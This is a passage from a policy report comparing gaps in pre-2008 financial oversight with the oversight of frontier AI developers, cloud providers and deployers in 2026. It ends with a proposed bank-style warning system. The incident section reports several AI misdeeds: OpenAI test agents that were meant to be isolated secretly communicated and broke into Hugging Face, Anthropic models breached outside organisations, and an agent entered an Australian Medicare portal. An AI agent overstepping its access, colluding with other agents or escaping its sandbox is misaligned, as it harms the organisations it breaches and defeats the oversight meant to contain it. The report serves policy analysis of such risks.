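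| Risky mortgage lending | Failure to act | The Federal Reserve could have set standards for all lenders | Regulator shopping, through the override of state laws |
| Washington Mutual | Failure to act | Examiners repeated their criticisms for years without formal enforcement | Dependence on fees, and limits on the FDIC's access |
| Bear Stearns | Failure to act | SEC staff saw the mortgage risk and did not press the firm to reduce it | Missing authority over a parent that refused to volunteer |
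| Citigroup | Failure to act | The Federal Reserve and the OCC had the power to question its mortgage exposure | A divided view among five agencies |
| Northern Rock | Failure to act | One regulator had responsibility for the bank and barely supervised it | Divided responsibility once the run began |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Failure to act | Its supervisors had identified weaknesses and were slow to make the bank fix them | Weaker rules after 2018 |

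## Who answers for each part of the frontier AI supply chain today?

Suppose a hospital uses software that helps nurses decide which patients to see first. The software relies on an OpenAI model, which runs in a Microsoft data centre. OpenAI is the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Microsoft is the cloud provider, which rents out the computers, and the hospital is the deployer, which uses the model in its own work. If the software gives dangerous advice, the Food and Drug Administration may be able to act against the software as a medical device. If OpenAI made false claims about the model, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could sue. But no federal agency is responsible for examining the whole chain.

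One company can also fill several roles. Google trains models, rents out computers and puts its models into its own products. Like the financial groups of 2006, it answers to different bodies for different businesses.

The table lists the main public bodies as of December 2026. It leaves out the courts, where people can sue over harm from an AI system.

| Part of the chain | Body | Legal power | What it protects | What it cannot see or reach |
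|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, US | FTC | Demand documents; sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Consumers | Dangers that do not harm consumers |
| Developers, US | Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force | None of its own over companies; advises the president | National security and American leadership in AI | Whatever companies choose not to tell it |
| Developers, California | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Receive incident reports; seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The public, against catastrophes | Incidents below the law's thresholds |
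| Developers, New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services, from January 2027 | Receive incident reports; make rules | The public, against catastrophes | Incidents before the law takes effect |
| Developers, EU | The Commission's AI Office | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, fine companies | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Most products that other companies build on a model |
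| Developers, Britain | AI Security Institute | None; it tests models by agreement | National security and public safety | Models that developers do not offer for testing |
| Cloud, US | Commerce Department | License chip exports; blacklist foreign companies | National security | What a lawful American customer does with rented computers |
| Cloud, EU | The EU's three financial supervisory authorities | Inspect critical technology suppliers and make recommendations | Financial firms' ability to keep operating | Cloud customers outside finance |
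| Cloud, Britain | Bank of England and two financial regulators | Make and enforce rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates | The stability of the financial system | Suppliers without a designation; customers outside finance |
| Deployers, US | Federal and state agencies for each sector | Apply existing laws on medicine, lending, employment and so on | Patients, borrowers, workers | How the developer trained and tested the model |
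| Deployers, EU | National authorities | Enforce bans now, and most high-risk duties from December 2027 | Health, safety and fundamental rights | The general-purpose model inside the product |
| Deployers, Britain | Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and medicines | Apply existing laws | Each regulator's usual public | How the developer trained and tested the model |

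### Europe's powers over developers

The European Union has the strongest powers over developers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on suppliers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

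The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Unlike in finance, the term covers large-scale harm to public health, safety or society, whether or not one company's failure spreads to others. These developers must assess and reduce such risks, secure their models and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

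The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

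It may struggle to do this often. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is more than the roughly 25 people who ran the SEC's programme for investment banks, but the unit has more firms to cover, and their technology changes within months.

European law also divides supervision. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, products that a developer builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other products. If the hospital were in Lyon, a French authority would oversee the triage software and the AI Office would oversee the model it runs on. The office has opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems with it, which should help if those companies use the channel.

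### State laws on frontier developers

In the US, only states have passed statutes written specifically for frontier AI developers. California's took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

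New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the general deadline to 72 hours. It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which absorbed the insurance department that Dinallo ran when AIG collapsed. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.

These laws give the public documents it did not have before and protect employees who report dangers. But neither California nor New York licenses models before release, and California has no standing team of examiners inside the companies. California therefore depends heavily on developers to notice an incident, classify it correctly and report it.

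### The White House accord and the task force

At the federal level, the most specific commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers of control: systems to monitor what models can do and whether they stay within bounds, an internal team to check those systems, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, so the accord does not include two of the largest cloud providers.

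In early December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will "aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by then too. The auditors may therefore start work before there are minimum standards to audit against. Still, this is more than the companies had promised in September, and some had already taken similar steps. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes experts who doubted that self-policing was enough. According to the accord, its steps might later become law.

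Trump's Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy on AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until February 2027, to advise the president. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, its first formal meeting discussed no new laws or rules, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of those leaders is building a system for developers to report breaches and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

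The warning followed news that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website between May and August. The department processed none of them. The task force said that reporting such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it did not say how it would check compliance or what penalties it might impose. Two days after the first meeting, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

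The task force can still put pressure on companies, because they want government contracts and good relations with the White House, and because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of the task force's vice chairs. This pressure can work quickly, but it depends on the president's priorities, which include American leadership in AI. The task force's report must also cover the consequences of excessive regulation.

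The administration also has a framework for reviewing frontier models. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group ARI, called in September for the framework to be published so that Congress could use it when writing a law.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC has the legal power to investigate AI developers. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each was more than 50 pages long and sought records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also planned to question senior executives under oath.

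The subpoenas may give the FTC the fullest view that any federal body has of these incidents, but its mandate is poorly suited to them. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that the benefits do not outweigh the injury. An agent that breaks into another company's servers during a test may not harm any consumers. A misleading safety claim would be an easier case. FTC chairman Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone else, but his opinion does not make them liable.

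State attorneys general have their own consumer protection powers. Eight of them sued OpenAI in mid-October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The suit mainly concerns the safety and mental health of young ChatGPT users, so it may not reveal much about the intrusions.

Britain relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Its AI Security Institute has technical staff who test models before and after release, but it has no statutory power to demand access or stop a release. A developer with nothing to gain from an unfavorable result could decline to take part.

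### What cloud providers must know about their customers

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and many developers rent at least some of them from cloud providers. A provider can usually see how much computing a customer is using and for how long, even if it cannot see what the customer is doing. That information could help reveal a large training run that nobody has reported, but American law makes little use of it.

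The Commerce Department's export controls are the main federal rules on who may use advanced chips. They are meant to keep the chips from China's armed forces and other adversaries, but for years they mostly covered sales, so the chips could still be rented. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 aimed at Chinese developers who rented restricted chips through data centres in other countries. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, and six others in Southeast Asia.

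Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times account in which Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. If the account is right, the delay may have had less to do with a lack of authority than with how officials used the authority they had.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity requirement was based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce never put the proposed rule into force. The rule would not have covered American customers, so the government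 would not have learned from it about training runs by OpenAI or Anthropic.

Financial supervisors have gone further because many banks rent computers from the same few companies, and a failure at one could stop payments at dozens of banks at once. An EU law that took effect in January 2025 lets the three European financial authorities designate critical technology suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. A supplier that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using it. The authorities designated the first 19 suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

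British regulators have had similar rules since January 2025, but the rules apply to a supplier only once the Treasury designates it. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. A 1962 law lets American bank supervisors examine companies that provide certain services to banks.

These arrangements address a danger much like the one in 2008, when firms that looked independent all depended on the same thing. They might also be useful if many banks came to rely on a single AI model. But an inspector who visits a data centre for this purpose checks whether banks could keep operating during an outage. The inspection doesn't cover what another customer is training in the same building.

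### What deployers must do

Deployers face the oldest and most detailed rules, because regulators already supervised hospitals, banks and employers before they used AI. An American lender may not discriminate by race, whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision. Some states have added rules about AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, Colorado replaced a broader 2024 law with one based mainly on notices, and the privacy group EPIC complained that important testing requirements had been removed.

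The EU's AI Act treats some uses as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring, policing and some medical devices. A company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and allow for human control. An organization that deploys the system must follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of it and stop using it if it becomes dangerous.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, so the software at the hospital in Lyon falls under the earlier date, about a year away. Data protection and medical device laws apply in the meantime. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also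 means Europe has started supervising developers well before its main supervision of deployers begins.

Some European bans already apply, including one on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports. On the same day, the European Commission used a separate law on online platforms to question Google, Apple and Meta about whether apps that create such images were available through their services.

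Sector regulators know their industries, but they depend on developers for information about the AI models used in them. Suppose an update makes a model worse at arithmetic, and the model then causes three dosing errors in hospitals, five wrong tax bills and a faulty loan calculation. Each regulator could reasonably treat the errors in its sector as isolated mistakes. No US regulator has a duty to collect the errors from every sector and trace them to the update.

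### Can Washington override state AI laws?

The Constitution lets federal law override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, and an agency can do so within the powers Congress has given it, but a president's order alone cannot.

Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a draft policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC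 opposed each step, arguing that neither the president nor the FTC had the power to override state laws.

EPIC's argument about the president is strong. Its argument against the FTC is probably right too, because no federal AI statute exists for a state law to conflict with, and states have long had consumer laws alongside the FTC's. When the OCC overrode state lending laws in 2004, it could at least cite the statutes that gave national banks their powers. But no court has settled the question for AI. Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled in the suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department, which suggests that a lawsuit can change a state's policy without a judgment. In a memorandum of 13 October, the Justice Department moved this work into a larger task force that also coordinates investigations of AI misuse, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New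 Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The July version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on frontier developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Existing state laws cover similar subjects. States could still regulate deployers and protect children.

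In November Trahan proposed changing the override from a ceiling to a floor, so that federal law would override only weaker state rules. If federal law required a developer to report an incident within 15 days and a state required a report within 72 hours, the state's deadline would stand under a floor but have no effect under a ceiling. But if the state's rule covered fewer kinds of incident than the federal one, it would be stricter in one respect and weaker in another, and someone would have to decide whether it still applied.

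Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argues that companies need one national standard. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, and estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption, which makes the figure a poor guide. Schruers gave a better example at a debate on 1 December, when he said that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. That conflict is real, but it concerns online safety, not frontier models. Few states regulate frontier developers directly, and a large company could probably meet the strictest reporting deadline everywhere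 fairly easily.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same audience that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of matters such as fraud and deepfakes. The National Governors Association took a similar position in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Many opponents of a broad override would therefore accept federal leadership on frontier models. They mainly fear that Congress will replace state rules with weak federal ones.

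The November elections made this less likely by giving Democrats majorities in both houses from January. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Even in a friendlier Congress, committees have their own jurisdictions to protect, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single select panel on AI.

### Three incidents in 2026

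In each of these cases, AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer as well as write text) reached someone else's systems.

| | Hugging Face | Tests by Irregular | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | From April | June |
| Who ran or tested the model | OpenAI, in its own evaluation | Irregular, a security contractor, for the developer | OpenAI |
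| Who was harmed or exposed | Hugging Face | Three outside organisations | The Australian government and possibly patients |
| Clearest legal duty to report | Hugging Face's, if the intruders reached personal data | The affected organisations', on the same condition | The Australian agency's, on the same condition |
| When the news came out | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | OpenAI told Australia on 10 September |

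Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

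It is unclear whether California's law required OpenAI to report this. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' secret communication might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that they were trying to do well in a test, not to deceive the company. If the law did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report the incident, which gives a deadline of 4 August counting from 20 July.

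European rules were not much clearer. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model with systemic risk. But the AI Act's duties depend on whether a company has put the model on the European market, which is debatable for a model still being tested, and the Commission had no power to impose fines until August. Hugging Face, the victim, could have had a clearer duty to report than OpenAI, whose agents broke in. If the intruders had reached Europeans' personal data and put those people at risk, Hugging Face would have had 72 hours to notify a data protection authority.

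The cloud provider, whichever company it was, had even less to report. No American rule required it to look for an escaped experiment, and doing so might have meant reading a customer's private data. Much of what the public knows comes from reports that OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood published in late August. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate, though doing so was largely its own choice.

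The company Irregular tests models' cybersecurity skills for developers. Mistakes in the set-up of its tests let models enter real companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April.

Current oversight barely covers a contractor like Irregular. It does not train frontier models, so California's reporting duty falls on the developer that hired it and begins only when the developer discovers the incident. If the contractor notices first, its contract determines whether it has to tell the developer. Prosecution would also be difficult, because the main federal hacking law requires intentional access and the testers apparently believed that their targets were simulated. The accord gives outside evaluators a larger role but does not say who should supervise them. Because evaluators need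 to test dangerous abilities, it is reasonable for somebody to inspect their safety precautions.

In the third case, in June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Australia has no law specific to frontier developers because it decided in 2025 to rely mainly on its existing laws. Its privacy law requires an organisation to report serious breaches of the personal information it holds, so any duty to tell patients would have fallen on the agency holding their information. But the agency could report the intrusion only if it knew about it, and OpenAI's staff in California were best placed to notice it.

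Australia needed to find out quickly so that it could close the weakness and check its records. California's law was not designed for that. Under the law, reports go to a state emergency office, the days are counted from discovery rather than from the intrusion, and a developer does not have to notify the owner of a system its agent entered.

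## Which lessons from 2008 carry over to frontier AI?

As in the financial cases, several public bodies had some connection to the AI incidents of 2026, but none was responsible for preventing them. However, each kind of gap in financial oversight had its own cause, and not every cause has a counterpart in AI.

| Problem in finance | Clear example | Closest counterpart in AI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
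| Missing authority | The private swaps market | Use of a model inside the company that built it | Strong |
| Mismatched mandate | The OTS at AIG | Consumer and investor agencies judging catastrophic risk | Strong |
| Divided view | AIG's swaps and securities lending | Dependence of many industries on the same models and clouds | Strong outside finance, partial within it |
| Regulator shopping | Countrywide's move to the OTS | Choice of jurisdiction; choice of auditor | Weak for jurisdiction, strong for auditors |
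| Failure to act | Washington Mutual | A supervisor with power and knowledge that does nothing | Little evidence yet |

### Models that only their developers use

In 2000 Congress took most private swaps trading away from the agencies that might have regulated it. The nearest counterpart in AI is developers' internal use of their newest models. Developers use these models to write code, run experiments and help build later models, often before any customer sees them. Most legal duties, however, begin when a model is released.

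In the conference paper *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) describes AI companies' internal use of their own models as one of the least governed parts of the field, although it often involves the most capable versions. The EU's AI Act imposes some duties during development but largely leaves out tools that a company never intends to sell. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but no official has to inspect the model or approve its use.

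A bill in Congress shows how easily lawmakers can miss this. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not have covered it.

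Other proposals do cover internal use. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Lau and colleagues report that the reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new ones.

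This gap may be easier to close than the one in swaps. Congress excluded swaps deliberately, with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve in favour. Internal use of AI models seems to have escaped regulation mainly because lawmakers wrote the rules as though models, like products, could hurt people only after being sold.

### Consumer and investor agencies

When the OTS examined a trillion-dollar group, it asked whether the group's small thrift was safe. The FTC has a similar problem when it investigates an AI agent that has broken into another company's servers, because its duty is to consumers.

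The SEC could soon have the same problem overseeing AI. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) says the new regulator would also report to the SEC. Thomas, who had proposed a similar body that April, thinks the SEC knows how to supervise such an organisation but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

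The SEC's mandate matters at least as much as its expertise. In overseeing frontier AI, it would mainly be concerned with whether investors received accurate information, as it was with mortgage bonds before 2008. If a developer told its shareholders everything about a dangerous model, the SEC might have no grounds to object.

An ill-fitting mandate can also lead an agency to act oddly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) treats this as one more case of the government stretching laws written for other purposes. While the OTS did too little under the wrong mandate, Commerce did a great deal without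 a public standard that a company could meet or a court could easily review.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, probably has the most relevant skills of any federal office. But as Mehta notes, it has no power to require incident reports or enforce anything.

### Dependence on the same models and clouds

In November 2007 the OTS and the Texas insurance regulator between them knew about both of AIG's large bets on mortgages, but nobody added them together. Something similar could happen with AI. If ten hospitals buy triage software from ten different companies that all rely on one of two models, both running in the same cloud provider's data centres, a single outage could stop the software at all ten hospitals.

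*Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88 percent of the business market for language models. Even allowing for Menlo's stake, the market is plainly concentrated, though market share doesn't show how hard it would be for a customer to switch.

Financial supervisors have started to look at this. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) explain that firms using the same few models may react to bad news in the same way at the same time, and that the models' suppliers are likely to be outside financial supervision. They compare this danger with AIG, whose trading partners could not see most of its other exposures and rushed to close their positions when it got into trouble. The comparison fits banks and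 funds that trade on a model's advice better than it fits the model's developers.

The Financial Stability Board said in October 2025 that monitoring of AI was still at an "early stage", because supervisors lacked data and common definitions. Outside finance, no American body is responsible for this monitoring. It should be easier than tracing conduits and swaps was in 2007, since a survey of a few developers and cloud companies about their largest customers would show much of who relies on them.

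Developers may also share weaknesses. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that works on similar systems at several companies. Each company sees only the attacks on its own model, so it may take an outsider to notice that several companies have the same problem.

### Choosing a jurisdiction or an auditor

American banks could change their supervisor by changing their charter. AI developers have less scope to choose their regulator, because many of the rules depend on where the customer is. A company that moves its headquarters out of Europe still has to obey the AI Act if it sells a model there, and if it withholds the model, it loses those sales. Internal use is easier to move, since a company could run experiments wherever oversight is lightest. This is a concern for future rules, but there is no good evidence that it has influenced where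 developers work so far.

The choice of auditor is a more immediate problem. Companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor, and each picks its own. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could try another.

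Anthropic's draft federal bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers to it within 72 hours. Registration could keep out incompetent evaluators, and the duty to report improves on a private contract. But Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), does not mention who would choose the evaluator. If the developer chooses, an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A public body could instead assign evaluators in turn, similar to how state and federal bank examiners rotate. For now, the shortage of people with the necessary skills would make that difficult.

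Thomas would fund an AI regulator through a charge on computing providers, so that no developer could threaten its budget as Washington Mutual could threaten the OTS's. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, modeled on those of national banks, and a new authority funded by charter fees. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), this is still a framework and not a bill. The new authority's reliance on fees would be less of a worry than the OTS's was, because a company could not take its fees to a rival agency.

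### Failure to act

In most of the financial cases, regulators failed to act. AI has few comparable cases because few public bodies have had both the power to stop a developer and the information to know when they should. The EU's AI Office comes closest, but it could not enforce the main rules until August. In November, more than two dozen House members formed a caucus that plans, among other things, to assess the causes of AI malfunctions, which would normally be an agency's job.

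The lack of examples is not reassuring. The OTS criticised Washington Mutual for years without forcing it to change, and a new AI agency could easily do the same. A supervisor therefore needs some obligation to respond to what it finds.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank supervisor can use a balance sheet to compare a bank's possible losses, in dollars, with its capital. The possible harms from AI, such as stolen medical records, a hospital death or help with a biological weapon, have no common unit, so nobody can add them up and compare the total with a buffer. Investors also gave some warning about Bear Stearns by demanding higher interest on its bonds, but Mehta concedes that no market continually prices the risk an AI developer poses to other people.

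Finance also has a long record of failures. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* warned in 2023 that AI had no past crises from which to build risk models, and that copying finance's models could miss important dangers. The lack of past crises is a handicap, but a record can also mislead, as a decade of small losses on conduits misled regulators before 2008.

A more serious difference is that frontier AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. A central bank can stop a run by lending, and a deposit insurer can pay customers after a bank fails. Many reforms since 2008 have tried to limit the damage from bank failures, for example by requiring the largest banks to issue debt that absorbs losses. No agency can recall a dangerous model once thieves have copied it, or compensate people the model has helped to kill. Oversight of the worst AI risks therefore has to rely almost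 entirely on prevention.

AI supervisors have one clear advantage, which is that only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and everyone knows who they are. A public body could keep staff inside each of them, which would have been impossible with thousands of mortgage brokers. But having few firms to watch does not ensure good supervision, since the SEC supervised only five investment banks and still did it badly.

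A model that helps someone make a weapon can also cause a disaster without harm spreading from company to company as it does in a run, so a regulator that looks mainly for connections between firms could miss the risk. Competition between developers is more like a run. Each may release a model early because it expects its rivals to, even if all of them would prefer to wait.

### A warning system based on bank rules

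Mehta's proposal, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the most detailed one that draws on finance. It covers models that developers use internally and has two layers.

In the first layer, company staff, outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches, and hidden flaws in a model's goals. A government coordinator would rank each report and send it to one of four working groups, for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have a plan ready, such as cutting a model's network access or warning other companies, and would refer extreme cases to the National Security Council. In the American version, the Commerce Department's export control bureau would receive the reports and CAISI would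 assess them.

The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies. One trigger is the same kind of jailbreak working on models from two or more developers within a reporting period. Another is several developers crossing a danger threshold at about the same time.

The second layer imitates bank capital rules. Its main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

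ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computing used to train the model, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely used system so far. Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent with C = 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A = 0.70 and R = 0.15. Multiplying these gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The rules use the higher values, so a company that withholds information faces tougher requirements. Here, the higher values give an ECAR of about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵.

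The second measure counts hours of safety testing, giving less weight to hours from testers who depend on the developer or have limited access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

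The model falls short of the 1,000 hours that the strictest tier requires. It also scores 0.62 on a test of whether it behaves safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer would have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from changing code that other products use, add no new users or tools, and arrange independent tests.

Requirements for the whole industry would tighten when an index showed faster capability growth and relax when it showed slower growth. The coordinator would have to explain its response to the index publicly but would keep the final say.

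Mehta has not tested any of this and describes the thresholds as illustrative. Neither agency has the authority to run the system, so it would begin as a voluntary pilot. He also accepts that bank-style ratios could give false assurance.

The formulas have their own problems. Because A and R compare each model with the leading one, they would not change if every model became twice as autonomous. ECAR would then miss the industry-wide build-up that the system is supposed to catch, unless computing had also grown or the other inputs to the index picked it up. Reach is also hard to judge in advance. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated before they broke into Hugging Face, so an assessor might have given them a very low R. Mehta would set a small minimum for powerful models, but that might not have been enough. AIGFP had made a similar mistake when its systems recorded zero exposure on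 its swaps. The developer in the example could also reach 1,000 hours by adding 1,373 hours of its own testing, with no more work by outsiders, although Mehta's list of controls would still require an independent evaluation.

The reporting layer looks more useful for now because it does not depend on a precise score and it specifies in advance who has to respond.

### Two broader comparisons with finance

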